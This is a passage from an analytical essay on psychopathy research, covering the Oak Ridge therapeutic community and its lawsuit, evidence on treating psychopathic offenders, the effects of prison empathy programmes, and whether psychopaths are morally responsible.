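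*Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* gives a very different impression. In six of seven brain-imaging studies, people with psychopathic traits showed reduced activity when they looked at emotional faces. But the review counts a study as positive if there was a reduction anywhere, whereas Deming and colleagues counted individual tests. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if there is no real effect, so six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds.

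In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen accuses other reviewers of hiding negative results. He and three colleagues found that 64.1 per cent of the 791 effects in 38 studies of brain structure were null. In 45 review articles on the subject, on average only 9 per cent of the effects mentioned were null, and 19 articles mentioned no null results. Someone using these articles to prepare expert evidence for a court would have been badly misled.

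But about 284 of the effects, or 36 per cent, were significant, and chance alone would produce only about 40. Larsen therefore cannot use the large share of null results to show that the brains do not differ. His stronger arguments are that the significant effects often go in opposite directions, and that drug use, medication or head injuries might explain them.

### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

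In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen attacks the diagnosis as a whole. He examines five common claims about psychopathic people: that they are exceptionally dangerous, do not respond to treatment, lack empathy, have impaired moral capacities and have abnormal brains. He thinks the evidence supports none of them, and calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", scientifically dead but still attractive to new generations of researchers.

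He wants courts and prisons to stop using the diagnosis. He says assessors in the United States and Canada screen at least tens of thousands of people for psychopathy each year, and a high score can keep a prisoner from getting parole or help a prosecutor argue for a death sentence.

Larsen also says that scientists have never documented anyone who fits all the common descriptions of a psychopath. This is a good reason to distrust the stereotype, but most researchers now treat psychopathic traits as a matter of degree. Similarly, some people are more outgoing than others, even if nobody fits every description of an extrovert.

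His claim that psychopathic offenders are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders seems to conflict with Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo's *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a review of earlier meta-analyses. They combined results from about 77,000 people and found a correlation of .284 between psychopathy and measures of dangerousness, such as violent reoffending and self-reported aggression. On the same assumptions as in the table, a man two standard deviations above average in psychopathy has a 72 per cent chance of being more dangerous than average. They call psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among mental disorders.

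Larsen compares psychopathic offenders with other offenders, whereas Gillespie and colleagues also included members of the public and children, so both could be right. The correlation was weaker for clinicians' ratings, which courts use, than for participants' ratings of themselves. Some psychopathy measures, including the PCL-R, count past offences towards the score, so part of the correlation just shows that people who have broken the law often do so again.

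Larsen and his colleagues accept in their review of empathy that checklist scores may be moderately correlated with reoffending. A correlation of .284 is moderate by most standards, so they and Gillespie disagree less about the facts than about what courts should do with them.

We can also infer very little about empathy from the link with violence. A man with six convictions for assault is more likely than most people to commit another assault, whether he feels nothing for his victims or cries over them afterwards. A parole board can take those convictions into account without deciding which is true.

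## The Oak Ridge programme and whether treatment makes psychopathic offenders worse

If the petrol station robber can feel for other people but seldom does, therapy might teach him to do it more often. Clinicians have mostly doubted this. Cleckley noticed that his psychopathic patients, unlike his other patients, saw nothing wrong with their behaviour, which gave them little reason to change. *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* (Larsen, 2019) cites a 1993 survey of 515 British forensic practitioners. Only 1 per cent thought psychopathic personality was always treatable, and most thought treatment could help only in some cases.

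Some experts, including Hare in his 1993 book, have warned that therapy can make psychopathic offenders worse. The PCL-R manual, which clinicians study when they learn to use the checklist, contains a similar warning. The best-known evidence comes from Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, where psychiatrists tried to teach violent men empathy and responsibility for one another.

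### The Social Therapy Unit

Morgan (2020), the judge who heard a lawsuit by former patients, describes the programme in detail in *Barker v. Barker*. Until the 1960s, Oak Ridge mostly kept its patients locked up and sedated, often for life. In 1965 the superintendent, Barry Boyd, hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker to develop a treatment that might allow some of them to leave.

Barker borrowed the idea of a *therapeutic community* from the British psychiatrist Maxwell Jones, whose patients shared in decisions and took responsibility for one another's recovery. He combined it with the philosophy of Martin Buber, and reasoned that if violent men learned to talk to each other honestly, their violence would fade. The hospital could not afford ordinary psychotherapy, so the patients would have to treat each other. Barker described the theory in a 1968 article, "Buber Behind Bars", written with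 a patient who had killed his girlfriend.

If a patient misbehaved, a committee of other patients investigated. A second committee could recommend drugs if it thought his illness was to blame, and a third could recommend punishment if it thought he had acted deliberately. Staff had a say only at the end. The unit had three nurses for 150 patients, and its attendants were effectively security guards. Douglas Tate, a psychologist who ran the unit in the late 1970s, agreed in court that "nine times out of ten" the patients who acted as teachers would be psychopaths.

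Barker used drugs to break down the men's psychological defences. The drugs included amphetamines, alcohol, LSD and scopolamine, which can cause delirium. He reported that patients hallucinated, ate little and barely slept, and that their pulses rose to between 140 and 160 beats per minute. Fellow patients watched over them, sometimes with a canvas strap joining their wrists. According to Morgan, neither Barker nor his successor, Gary Maier, described in any detail how the men were supposed to recover afterwards.

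The English psychiatrist John Gunn visited Oak Ridge around 1970 and saw a young man rolling on the floor in delirium after a scopolamine injection. Staff said other patients would look after him so that he could be reborn into a caring group. When Gunn asked what this "psychopath" had done, they said the man had repeatedly stolen money from his mother.

Staff locked groups of naked men in the "total encounter capsule", a soundproof, windowless room eight feet by ten, for as long as 11 days. The lights stayed on, and the men took liquid food through straws in the wall. Staff often put men with schizophrenia in with men they considered psychopaths, expecting each to learn from the other. Barker reported that 90 per cent of the patients found the capsule helpful, but these men hoped that the same doctors would recommend their release.

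Patients who broke the rules, threatened suicide or did not talk enough could end up in a disciplinary programme. After several days alone in a bare cell, a man joined a group whose members sat on a stone floor with their legs straight out. He could move only four times in a session of about four hours, and only with permission from the patient in charge. To leave, he had to go 14 days in a row without a mistake, even a slip of the tongue.

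Many people admired the unit. Thornton and Blud quote a Canadian government report that said, "Here psychopaths are treated with success." A 1977 study for Ontario's ombudsman called it "an exciting program", although it warned that patients could abuse the disciplinary system. But Harris and Rice, two psychologists who worked at Oak Ridge, say that nobody had properly checked whether the treatment worked. They also say that a power struggle between the unit's clinical leaders and its nursing staff wrecked the programme in 1978, though parts of it continued until 1983.

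### What the men did after release

Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier published the missing evaluation in 1992. They compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme with 146 men who had not, most of whom had gone to prison. They matched the two groups on age, criminal history and the offence that had brought each man into custody. They used old files to score everyone on Hare's checklist, and counted a score of 25 or more as psychopathic. Larsen reports that 92 men reached that threshold, 46 of whom had been through the programme.

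The researchers used police and hospital records to follow the men for an average of ten and a half years. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) gives the percentages who reoffended.

| | Oak Ridge programme | No programme |
|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy scores: any offence | 87% | 90% |
| High psychopathy scores: violent offence | 77% | 55% |
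| Lower scores: any offence | 44% | 58% |
| Lower scores: violent offence | 22% | 39% |

High scorers who had been through the programme were about as likely to reoffend as those who had not, but much more likely to commit a violent offence. Lower scorers who had been through it were less likely to do either.

With 46 high scorers in each group, the 22-point difference in violence has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 41 points, even if the groups were otherwise alike. They may not have been, because the men were not assigned at random. Courts usually have a reason for sending one robber to a psychiatric hospital and another to prison, and matching the men on age and criminal history may not account for it.

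However, a general difference between hospital patients and prisoners would not easily explain why the high scorers did worse and the others did better. The study is therefore some evidence that Oak Ridge harmed men with high psychopathy scores. It is much weaker evidence about therapy in general, because very little therapy resembles the Oak Ridge programme, which involved nudity, delirium and sitting motionless on a stone floor.

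### Better manipulators or angrier men?

Rice and her colleagues suggested that all the patients learned to read other people's feelings, see things from their point of view and talk about emotions. They thought the lower scorers used these skills to get on with people, while the psychopathic men used them to manipulate and exploit people. If so, the psychopathic men gained cognitive empathy from the programme but had no wish to use it kindly.

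This was a conjecture, since the study measured reoffending, not whether anyone had become better at reading or manipulating people. The results also don't fit the conjecture very well, because men often resort to violence when they can't get their way by charm. If Oak Ridge had produced skilled manipulators, we might have expected more fraud and fewer arrests. A course on other people's feelings would help the pension swindler deceive her victims, but it would not make her more likely to be violent.

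A study by Hare and three colleagues in 2000 seems to support the conjecture. They followed 278 men from seven English prisons, some of whom had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. The courses' effect on reconviction did not depend on the men's total psychopathy scores. But among men with strong interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, 86 per cent of those who had taken the courses were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. Hare and his colleagues thought such men might be learning how to exploit people.

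Skeem and colleagues point out that education and job training had a similar effect in the same prisons. A prisoner might use a social skills course to become a better liar, but it is harder to see how learning a trade would help him lie. The courses did not reduce reconviction among the other prisoners either, so they may simply have been bad.

Gillespie describes a therapy that trains people to understand thoughts and feelings and cope with their effects. It reduced aggression in people with antisocial personality disorder, which is also evidence against the idea that teaching psychopathic offenders about feelings is dangerous. However, many of the people treated would not have high psychopathy scores.

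The New Zealand psychologist Devon Polaschek explains the Oak Ridge results differently. In Science News' *Rehab for psychopaths*, she argues that psychopathic prisoners respond to criticism and punishment with much more hostility than other prisoners. At Oak Ridge they broke more rules, so they received more punishment, which made them angrier and led them to break more rules. On this account, they became more violent because of years of harsh treatment, not because the programme taught them anything about other people's minds that they could misuse.

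Some of the study's data fit this explanation. As Skeem and colleagues note, the psychopathic men spent more time in seclusion and in the disciplinary programme, and the men with worse disciplinary records reoffended more. But a man who attacks people in hospital will probably be punished more there and attack more people after release, whether or not the punishment affects him. Apparently nobody has tested whether the programme's effect remains after taking discipline into account. Even that test would not show whether punishment made the men more violent or they were punished more because they were already violent.

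Psychopathic men may also have learned from being in charge. For years they sat on committees that could recommend punishments, supervised drugged men and decided when other patients could move, usually without professional supervision. Someone who enjoyed this power might leave more willing to use force. None of the evidence tests this explanation either, and all three could be partly true.

### The patients' lawsuit

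Twenty-eight former patients sued Barker, Maier and the province of Ontario. Their lawyers argued that the doctors had experimented on them, while the province's lawyers called the programmes innovative treatment. Morgan decided that the programmes were both treatment and research, and described the treatment as "unproven and ultimately ineffective" and the research as "unstructured and haphazard".

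A central dispute was whether the patients had freely consented. Many had signed forms, and some were keen to take the drugs. But Maier accepted that patients who wanted their freedom understood that they had to take part in the system. One plaintiff, Reginald Barker, had helped write a letter to a newspaper praising the LSD sessions. When a lawyer asked whether he had thought LSD was a cure for psychopathy, he answered, "It was a cure to get me out of the hospital." In a 1975 BBC interview, Boyd had acknowledged that the unit used techniques similar to brainwashing, including sleep deprivation and group pressure, but said the staff did not use the term.

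Morgan ruled that the doctors and the province had committed assault and battery and had breached their *fiduciary duty*, the duty to put the interests of people in their care first. He found that 18 of the 28 had suffered long-term harm, which was substantial in three cases, and that the other ten had suffered only short-term harm. *Oak Ridge*, a page by the patients' law firm, Rochon Genova, gives the total damages as about $9.6 million. *Court of Appeal decision ‘monumental victory’ for psychiatric patients* (McKiernan, 2022) reports that individual awards ranged from $1,000 to $2.7 million.

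In 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding on fiduciary duty but reversed the one on assault. Rochon Genova says the court upheld the finding of battery for nine of the patients and reduced the total damages by about 6 per cent. In March 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal (*His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker*, 2023).

The courts had to decide whether the doctors had wronged and harmed these patients, some of whom had schizophrenia, not whether men with high psychopathy scores had become more violent than they would have been in prison. But the trial evidence makes it hard to treat the 1992 study as a fair test of whether such men respond to therapy.

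### Treatment elsewhere

A more conventional therapeutic community, with professional supervision, opened in Saskatoon, Saskatchewan, in 1980. Ogloff, Wong and Greenwood (1990), in *Treating Criminal Psychopaths in a Therapeutic Community Program*, studied 80 men there. The men with high psychopathy scores were less motivated and improved less than the low scorers. They also left sooner, after 104 days on average compared with 242.

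The short stays make the result hard to interpret, because a treatment that fails when cut short might work if completed. Olver, in *Treatment of psychopathic offenders*, also describes psychopathic offenders as likely to leave programmes early. In a study of adolescent sex offenders that Skeem and colleagues cite, 30 per cent of the high scorers who completed treatment later committed a violent offence, compared with 80 per cent of those who did not. Treatment may have helped the boys who finished, but boys with enough self-control to finish a long programme might have committed less violence anyway.

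In 2002 the psychologist Randall Salekin combined 44 studies of treatment for psychopathy. As Skeem and colleagues report, he found an average success rate of 62 per cent across all treatments, compared with about 20 per cent in control groups. Therapeutic communities had the lowest rate, at 25 per cent. For people whom researchers had identified using Hare's checklist, the average success rate was 57 per cent.

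These figures are probably too optimistic. Some of the studies defined psychopathy so loosely that they included juvenile delinquents. "Success" also meant different things in different studies, from clinical improvement to fewer crimes. If success is measured by a therapist's opinion, a charming, dishonest patient may appear to have recovered. Salekin's review gives us reason to think some treatments may work, but it does not show that six in ten psychopathic offenders can recover.

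In a 1999 study of 283 imprisoned sex offenders in Kingston, Ontario, Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree found that men who had high psychopathy scores and behaved well in treatment were over five times as likely as the rest to commit a serious new offence. This looked like proof that they had fooled their therapists. But when Barbaree later returned to the question with a longer follow-up and more complete records, good behaviour in treatment no longer predicted serious reoffending.

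Skeem and colleagues studied 871 psychiatric patients living in the community, 72 of whom they classed as psychopathic. The psychopathic patients seemed as likely as the others to become less violent if they received enough ordinary outpatient treatment. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients who received more treatment and those who received less, but could not adjust for unrecorded ones. These patients may also have had little in common with the men at Oak Ridge.

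Later reviewers have mostly rejected the claim that psychopathic offenders are untreatable. In 2004 Karen D'Silva, Conor Duggan and Lucy McCarthy concluded that researchers had not established that people with high checklist scores respond badly to treatment. Larsen argued in 2019 that the belief rests largely on unscientific conclusions, and his 2020 review with Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths found little support for it. They are right that clinicians have been far too confident that treatment fails. But this does not show that treatment works, and very few studies have compared treated psychopathic offenders with a similar untreated group.

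More encouraging results come from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, which takes boys whom ordinary juvenile institutions cannot manage. The staff try to avoid the cycle of defiance and punishment that Polaschek blames for the results at Oak Ridge. They offer intensive therapy, and boys can quickly earn privileges by behaving well. In 2006 the psychologist Michael Caldwell and his colleagues compared 141 boys with high psychopathy scores, some from Mendota and some from ordinary institutions. Over two years, the boys from ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to commit violence.

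These boys weren't randomly assigned either, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. If the adjustment worked, boys with strong psychopathic traits can at least learn to be less violent. The results also fit Polaschek's explanation, but Mendota differed from ordinary institutions in so many ways that we can't tell how much its lighter use of punishment contributed.

### Less crime or more concern

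A robber may stop robbing people because he has come to care about potential victims, or because age and injury have made robbery harder. His police record would look the same in either case. A prison has good reason to be satisfied with both outcomes, but only the first would show that moral motivation can be taught.

There is little evidence for that kind of change in adults. Hare and two colleagues wrote in 2013 that there was no evidence that treatment changes the personality of psychopathic people, though they thought staff could manage these people's behaviour. The results from Mendota are compatible with this, since a boy can learn that he will lose privileges for violence and still care no more than before when he hurts someone.

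An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a study that came a little closer to measuring concern. Psychiatric nurses repeatedly assessed 74 offenders with personality disorders over 20 months of treatment. Offenders with high psychopathy scores improved about as much as the others in social behaviour, insight and willingness to accept responsibility, though some of them did less well. But a man can learn to say what nurses like to hear about his responsibility, and Cleckley would have explained the improvement that way.

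Studies of young children have looked more directly for changes in concern for others. Psychologists can't diagnose psychopathy in a four-year-old, but they can measure *callous-unemotional traits*, such as a lack of guilt and little interest in other people's feelings. As Gillespie reports, a 2018 study adapted a parenting programme for children aged three to six who had these traits. The researchers coached parents to be warmer and more responsive, to rely on rewards more than punishments, and to encourage their children to respond to other people's distress. Afterwards the children were less aggressive and had fewer callous-unemotional traits.

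Blair's theory suggests why this approach might work. If other people's crying doesn't trouble a child much, scolding him for making someone cry may teach him only to avoid being caught. Praising him for comforting his sister gives him another reason to notice when she is upset. He may comfort her for the praise at first and later come to care about her, though the study could not show whether this happened.

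The pilot had only 23 families and no comparison group, so some of the children might have improved without the programme. Parents who have spent weeks learning to be warmer may also see their children more kindly and rate them as less callous, even if the children have barely changed. A better test would assign families at random and have strangers who did not know which families had been coached watch how the children reacted when someone got hurt.

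## Do prison programmes that teach empathy reduce reoffending?

Prisons still taught empathy after Oak Ridge. Later courses relied on discussion and role-play, and most participants would not have had high psychopathy scores. By 2010, between 87 and 95 per cent of North American treatment programmes for sex offenders tried to increase empathy for victims, according to a survey cited in *Victim Empathy Intervention With Sexual Offenders*, a review of such work.

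A man on one of these courses might read survivors' accounts of abuse and discuss with his group how his own victim may have felt. He might also write himself a letter as if from his victim, or act out his offence, playing the victim.

The case for prison courses that teach empathy depends on three claims: that people commit crimes partly because they lack empathy, that a course can give them more of it, and that people who gain empathy will commit fewer crimes. If any of these is false, the courses will not work as their designers intended.

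### Do offenders lack empathy?

In *Empathy and offending*, Jolliffe and Farrington (2004) combined studies that compared the empathy scores of offenders and other people. Offenders had clearly lower cognitive empathy but only slightly lower affective empathy. The link between low empathy and offending was stronger for violent offenders than for sex offenders, although sex offenders are most often sent on empathy courses. The difference between offenders and other people disappeared when the comparison controlled for intelligence or social class.

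The comparison between people of equal intelligence fits two explanations. The first is that empathy has little to do with crime. Poverty, for example, might make a boy more likely to be arrested and also, for separate reasons, more likely to score badly on an empathy questionnaire. The second is that people of lower intelligence may find it harder to work out what others feel, and commit more crimes as a result. In that case, comparing only people of equal intelligence would hide a real effect of empathy, and intelligence would help people behave better by helping them understand one another.

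Van Langen, Wissink and colleagues, in *The relation between empathy and offending*, later combined 38 studies with 6,631 participants. Offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than other people in cognitive empathy and 0.19 lower in affective empathy. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 42 per cent of offenders have more affective empathy than the average non-offender. These results are a problem for courses that try to make men feel their victims' pain, because offenders seem to differ from other people more in understanding others' feelings than in sharing them.

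The link between empathy and aggression is also weak. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined 106 results from students, offenders and the general public, and found an average correlation of −.11. The correlation was −.20 for verbal aggression, −.12 for physical aggression and −.09 for sexual aggression. With a correlation of −.11, a man whose empathy is two standard deviations below average has a 59 per cent chance of being more aggressive than average, compared with 50 per cent for a man of average empathy.

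Most of these studies used a few questionnaires on which people described their own empathy. If some bullies think of themselves as sensitive, the measured correlation will be weaker than the true one.

Prisons also need to know whether convicted men who lack empathy are more likely to reoffend. The psychologists Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon combined five studies of this question, covering 1,745 sex offenders. Those who seemed to lack empathy for their victims were no more likely than the others to commit another sexual offence.

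However, these studies relied on the impressions of clinicians and probation officers, who often just recorded whether a man had empathy. In one study, they recorded whether he was concerned about his victim's welfare, but he might have been concerned only because a badly injured victim meant a longer sentence. The result shows that such impressions are a poor guide to who will reoffend, but it doesn't show that empathy makes no difference.

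Clinicians can also mistake excuses for a lack of empathy. Sex offenders often play down the harm they have done, and people commonly make excuses like this to avoid feeling ashamed. A man who felt nothing for his victim would have less need to persuade himself that she didn't mind.

### Raising the score

*Empathy training, sex offenders and re-offending* (Wastell, Cairns and Haywood, 2009) evaluated a programme designed to increase sex offenders' empathy. The men scored considerably higher on empathy measures after the programme, but became no better at recognising signs of other people's feelings. Wastell and colleagues suggest that failing to notice fear and distress may be an important reason why treated men reoffend, though they describe their findings as tentative.

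The higher scores may have reflected a real change, since a man can care about his wife's feelings and still be bad at reading them. But we would expect the same results if the men had mainly learned how an empathetic person would answer the questionnaire.

The prisoners were not necessarily lying. A prisoner who hopes for parole has a reason to give the right answers, but one who has spent months talking about feelings may sincerely come to think of himself as sensitive. If he believed that his victim's silence meant she had consented, and then learned that many victims are too frightened to report abuse, he will also answer questions about victims differently. Learning this could help prevent reoffending if the false belief helped him to offend, but not if he never cared whether she consented.

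Some men probably feel more for their victims by the end of a programme. But a man who cries over a letter in a classroom may feel nothing for a different person two years later, when he is drunk and angry. People can also feel sorry for someone without being willing to give anything up for them, like a passer-by who crosses the road to escape an injured stranger's distress. A questionnaire can record a change in what a man believes, how he sees himself or what he feels when prompted, even if his motives have not changed.

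The Forgiveness Project, a British charity, runs a prison course called Restore that had much less effect on scores. *Evaluation of The Forgiveness project within prisons* (Adler and Mir, 2012) describes an intensive group course built around the personal stories of victims and offenders. At least one former offender and one victim or survivor of serious crime help to lead each course. It aims to get prisoners to take more responsibility early in their sentences and leaves them to find their own way to change.

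The researchers compared participants with similar prisoners who had not taken the course, and followed participants up after three months and a year. The course had only a limited effect on questionnaire answers. Middlesex University's *Prof Joanna R Adler*, a summary of the research, suggests that this may be because the prisoners could talk about empathy before they started. The interviews were more encouraging. Many prisoners said they had felt isolated, mistrustful and hostile, and had seen forgiveness as weak, but now saw it as a sign of strength.

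Interviews can pick up changes that questionnaires miss. A prisoner may agree both before and after a course that he cares about other people, but mean something more serious by it the second time. However, people who enjoyed a course may exaggerate how much it changed them, and these prisoners liked Restore much more than similar programmes.

Adler and Mir did not measure reoffending. In written evidence to Parliament, The Forgiveness Project says the prison service advised it to measure intermediate outcomes, because changes in reoffending can rarely be attributed to a single course. Adler and Mir concluded that Restore "potentially has an impact on recidivism". On its website, The Forgiveness Project leaves out "potentially" and says they found that the course has an impact.

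### The Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme

Much better evidence about reoffending comes from the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme, which prisons in England and Wales introduced in the early 1990s. Groups of eight men met for about 180 hours. Empathy for victims was one of several components and took up about a fifth of the time. Staff also challenged beliefs that the men used to justify their crimes, and asked each man for an account of his offence that agreed with his victim's statement.

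*Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) compared 2,562 men who had started the programme with 13,219 sex offenders who had not. The men left prison between 2002 and 2012, and the researchers followed them for an average of 8.2 years.

The researchers could not simply compare the two groups, because the treated men already had a higher risk of sexual reoffending. They used 87 facts about the men, such as previous offences and sentence length, to estimate how likely each one was to enter the programme. They then compared treated men with untreated men who had been about as likely to enter it. Many suitable men had missed out because their prison did not run the programme or had no places left.

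The table shows the percentages who reoffended.

| | Took the programme | Matched men who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All men: any sexual offence | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| All men: offence involving indecent images of children | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Men imprisoned for serious sexual offences against adults: any sexual offence | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| Men who also started an extended programme: any sexual offence | 17.5% | 10.0% |

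The two-point difference in the first row amounts to about 50 extra reoffenders among the 2,562 men. The difference was 0.2 points after two years and grew over time. On most other measures, including violent and non-sexual offences, similar percentages of the two groups reoffended.

The study is better evidence that the programme did little good than that it did harm. When deciding whom to treat first, staff considered how likely each man seemed to commit another serious offence, and looked for signs such as sadism or a sexual interest in children. Mews and colleagues had little information about such interests, so the treated men may have been more dangerous than the men they were matched with. This problem is probably worst for the extended programme, because staff gave even more weight to these interests when choosing men for it.

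Mews and colleagues calculated how large this hidden difference would have to be for the apparent harm to stop being statistically significant. If a third of the treated men had strongly deviant interests, such men would need a 20.3 per cent chance of entering the programme, compared with 14.7 per cent for other men, and a 9.6 per cent chance of reoffending, compared with 6.7 per cent. Differences of that size seem quite possible.

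Only much larger differences could hide a real benefit. The results would be compatible with a programme that cut reoffending by two percentage points only if men with deviant interests had a 26.0 per cent chance of entering it, compared with 13.7 per cent for others, and were about twice as likely to reoffend. This is harder to believe, since the researchers had already accounted for each man's record of sexual offences.

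If the programme did harm, the group sessions may be to blame. Mews and colleagues suggest that men who heard one another's stories may have come to see their own behaviour as more normal, or may have exchanged contacts. The study could count only proven offences, so it is also possible that the treated men did not reoffend more but were caught more often.

An earlier evaluation had more favourable results. It covered men serving at least four years who took the programme between 1992 and 1994. Within two years of release, 2.6 per cent of them were reconvicted of a sexual offence, compared with 2.8 per cent of an untreated group. The difference was larger for sexual and violent offences combined, at 4.6 per cent of treated men and 8.1 per cent of untreated men. The later study, which was much larger and followed men for longer, found no similar reduction in violence.

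We cannot tell from either evaluation what the empathy exercises achieved. Mews and colleagues did not measure whether the men's empathy had increased, and if one part of the programme helped and another did harm, the effects may have cancelled out. The programme's content also changed over the years, and it no longer includes the empathy exercises.

Nana Landenberger and Mark Lipsey came closer to testing the exercises in 2005, when they combined 58 studies of cognitive-behavioural programmes for offenders of all kinds. Seven of the programmes included work on how crime affects victims, and these tended to reduce reoffending less than the others. Because there were only seven, something else about them may explain the difference. For example, therapists may have made the men so ashamed that they became defensive.

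In one study of a national prison programme, 28 of the 46 men interviewed named the empathy work as the most helpful or enlightening part, though some also called it traumatising. But they were describing what had affected them most, and had not yet had to cope outside prison. They may also have known which answer the interviewers hoped to hear.

### Teaching young offenders to read faces

Much simpler training seems, at first sight, to have worked better. In *Improving Negative Emotion Recognition in Young Offenders Reduces Subsequent Crime*, Hubble, Bowen and colleagues (2015) studied 50 boys aged 12 to 18 under the supervision of youth offending services in and around Cardiff. Twenty-four had about two hours of computer training in recognising happiness, sadness, fear and anger. They identified expressions that became steadily fainter, copied them in a mirror and described times they had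 felt the same emotion. The other 26 had only their usual supervision.

The trained boys became significantly better at recognising fear, sadness and anger, and the others did not. The trained boys got no better at recognising disgust, which the training did not cover. An improvement like this is hard to fake because the test had right and wrong answers.

Hubble and colleagues then compared each boy's offences in the six months before and after. Youth offending services rate the seriousness of offences from 1 to 8. The average rating fell from 2.92 to 1.76 among the trained boys and from 2.24 to 1.57 among the others. Only the fall among the trained boys was statistically significant, and Hubble and colleagues concluded that the training had made the boys' crimes less serious.

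These results do not show that the training made the boys' offences less serious. The average seriousness score fell by 1.16 points among the trained boys and 0.67 among the others, and a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The trained boys had also committed somewhat more serious offences beforehand, so their average had more room to fall. Hubble and colleagues tried to adjust for this, but when they compared the two groups directly after the training, they found no significant difference in how serious their offences were, how many they committed or how soon they reoffended. Twelve of the 24 trained boys reoffended, compared with ten of the other 26.

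The researchers did not assign boys to the groups at random either, but put those whom caseworkers expected to miss sessions in the untrained group. If anything, this should have made the training look more effective, because boys who keep appointments may also be better at avoiding trouble.

The experiment shows that young offenders can quickly learn to read faces, but not that this changes their behaviour. Blair's theory gives some reason to hope that it might, since a boy cannot be troubled by fear he doesn't notice. But a mugger who learns to recognise fear may just use that skill to choose victims.

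Hubble and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mark Dadds and others, who trained children with behaviour problems to recognise emotions. Parents and teachers saw no improvement in the group as a whole, but they did see one in the children with callous-unemotional traits. The experiment would be worth repeating with a larger group, because on Blair's theory children with these traits have the most to gain.

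### Building Choices

England and Wales have a new course called Building Choices. As Gillespie notes, it is not designed for particular types of offence, so people convicted of burglary, domestic violence or sexual assault can take the same course. It teaches them to manage their emotions, build healthy relationships and find a sense of purpose. People who need less help have 21 group sessions and five individual ones, and the rest have 46 group sessions and six individual ones.

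*The Next Generation of Accredited Offending Behaviour Programmes* (Love, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in three prisons and two probation regions. Of the 78 people who started, 53 finished. Ratings improved for skills such as managing one's thoughts and understanding one's emotions, and interviews with staff and participants mostly supported the ratings.

The study had no comparison group, and some of the ratings came from the staff who taught the course. Love and colleagues did not measure reoffending and warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. They call the course promising, which is fair, but Oak Ridge and the Core programme also seemed promising to the people who ran them. The Ministry of Justice (2025) reports that the prison and probation service has since approved the course for national use.

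Participants liked that Building Choices focused on them and their future and not on their crimes. Some missed an older exercise about how they had thought and behaved when they were offending. Some staff worried that the programme included too little work on the offences themselves, especially sexual offences and violence against partners.

The new approach could reduce crime without making anyone more compassionate. A man who learns to leave the room when he is losing his temper will hurt his girlfriend less often, whether he leaves for her sake or to stay out of prison.

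### What a failed course can tell us about empathy

Even if empathy matters a lot to how people treat each other, we should not expect a course to have a large effect, so the Core programme's results are not good evidence that empathy matters little.

A course that raised men's empathy by half a standard deviation would be impressive. If the correlation of −.09 between empathy and sexual aggression exists entirely because empathy restrains people, such a course would lower the men's tendency towards sexual aggression by 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 standard deviations. If 8 per cent of them would otherwise have committed another sexual offence, and the tendency follows a bell curve, about 7.4 per cent would now do so. Even a study as large as the one by Mews and colleagues would probably not detect that difference of six men in every thousand. If the true correlation is twice as strong, about 6.7 per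 cent would reoffend.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to prevent crime by teaching empathy, but it leaves open how much empathy matters to morality. The correlation describes people who mostly have some empathy. Small differences in eyesight among licensed drivers may have little to do with accidents, even though a blind person could not drive safely. Similarly, small differences in empathy may have little effect on how people behave, although having none might matter a great deal.

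Empathy also competes with other motives. A man may pity a child and still abuse the child because his sexual interest is stronger, just as a father may love his family and still spend the rent money on drink. His crime shows that empathy was not enough to stop him, but nobody in the debate between Hume and Kant claimed that it always would be.

Nichols and Blair try to explain how people come to see hurting others as wrong. Blair thinks this happens in early childhood, when other children's crying begins to trouble us. Most of the men on the Core programme had presumably passed that stage decades earlier, and already knew that rape was wrong when they committed it. To test Blair's theory, researchers would need to follow small children who differ in how much crying troubles them, and see which ones later think that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it.

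## Must an agent feel in order to be morally responsible?

Some philosophers think it would be unfair to blame the petrol station robber if he was incapable of feeling anything for the attendant he injured. They also think he would not deserve to suffer for what he did.

"Responsible" has at least two meanings here. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong follows the philosopher David Shoemaker in separating attributability from accountability. An act is *attributable* to you if it expresses your character. You are *accountable* for it if other people can reasonably resent you for it, punish you and expect you to feel remorse. A vicious dog's bite expresses its character, but nobody expects the dog to be sorry. The robbery expressed the robber's character, so the dispute is about whether he is accountable.

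On the view that Sinnott-Armstrong uses, people are accountable only if they can recognise reasons for or against an act and control their behaviour accordingly. An impulsive robber may have poor control, but philosophers who excuse psychopaths usually say that psychopaths cannot recognise moral reasons.

### Excusing the robber

The legal philosopher Antony Duff argued in 1977 that the psychopath is an outsider to our moral practices. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, contrasts this outsider with a rebel, who understands what other people value and rejects it. On this view, the psychopath never understood why those things matter to anyone. Sackris quotes a 2004 article in which Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett conclude that psychopaths "cannot meet the requirement of moral understanding in the criminal code". Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, lists other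 reasons philosophers have given for the same conclusion, such as that psychopaths lack moral rationality or that they are not full persons.

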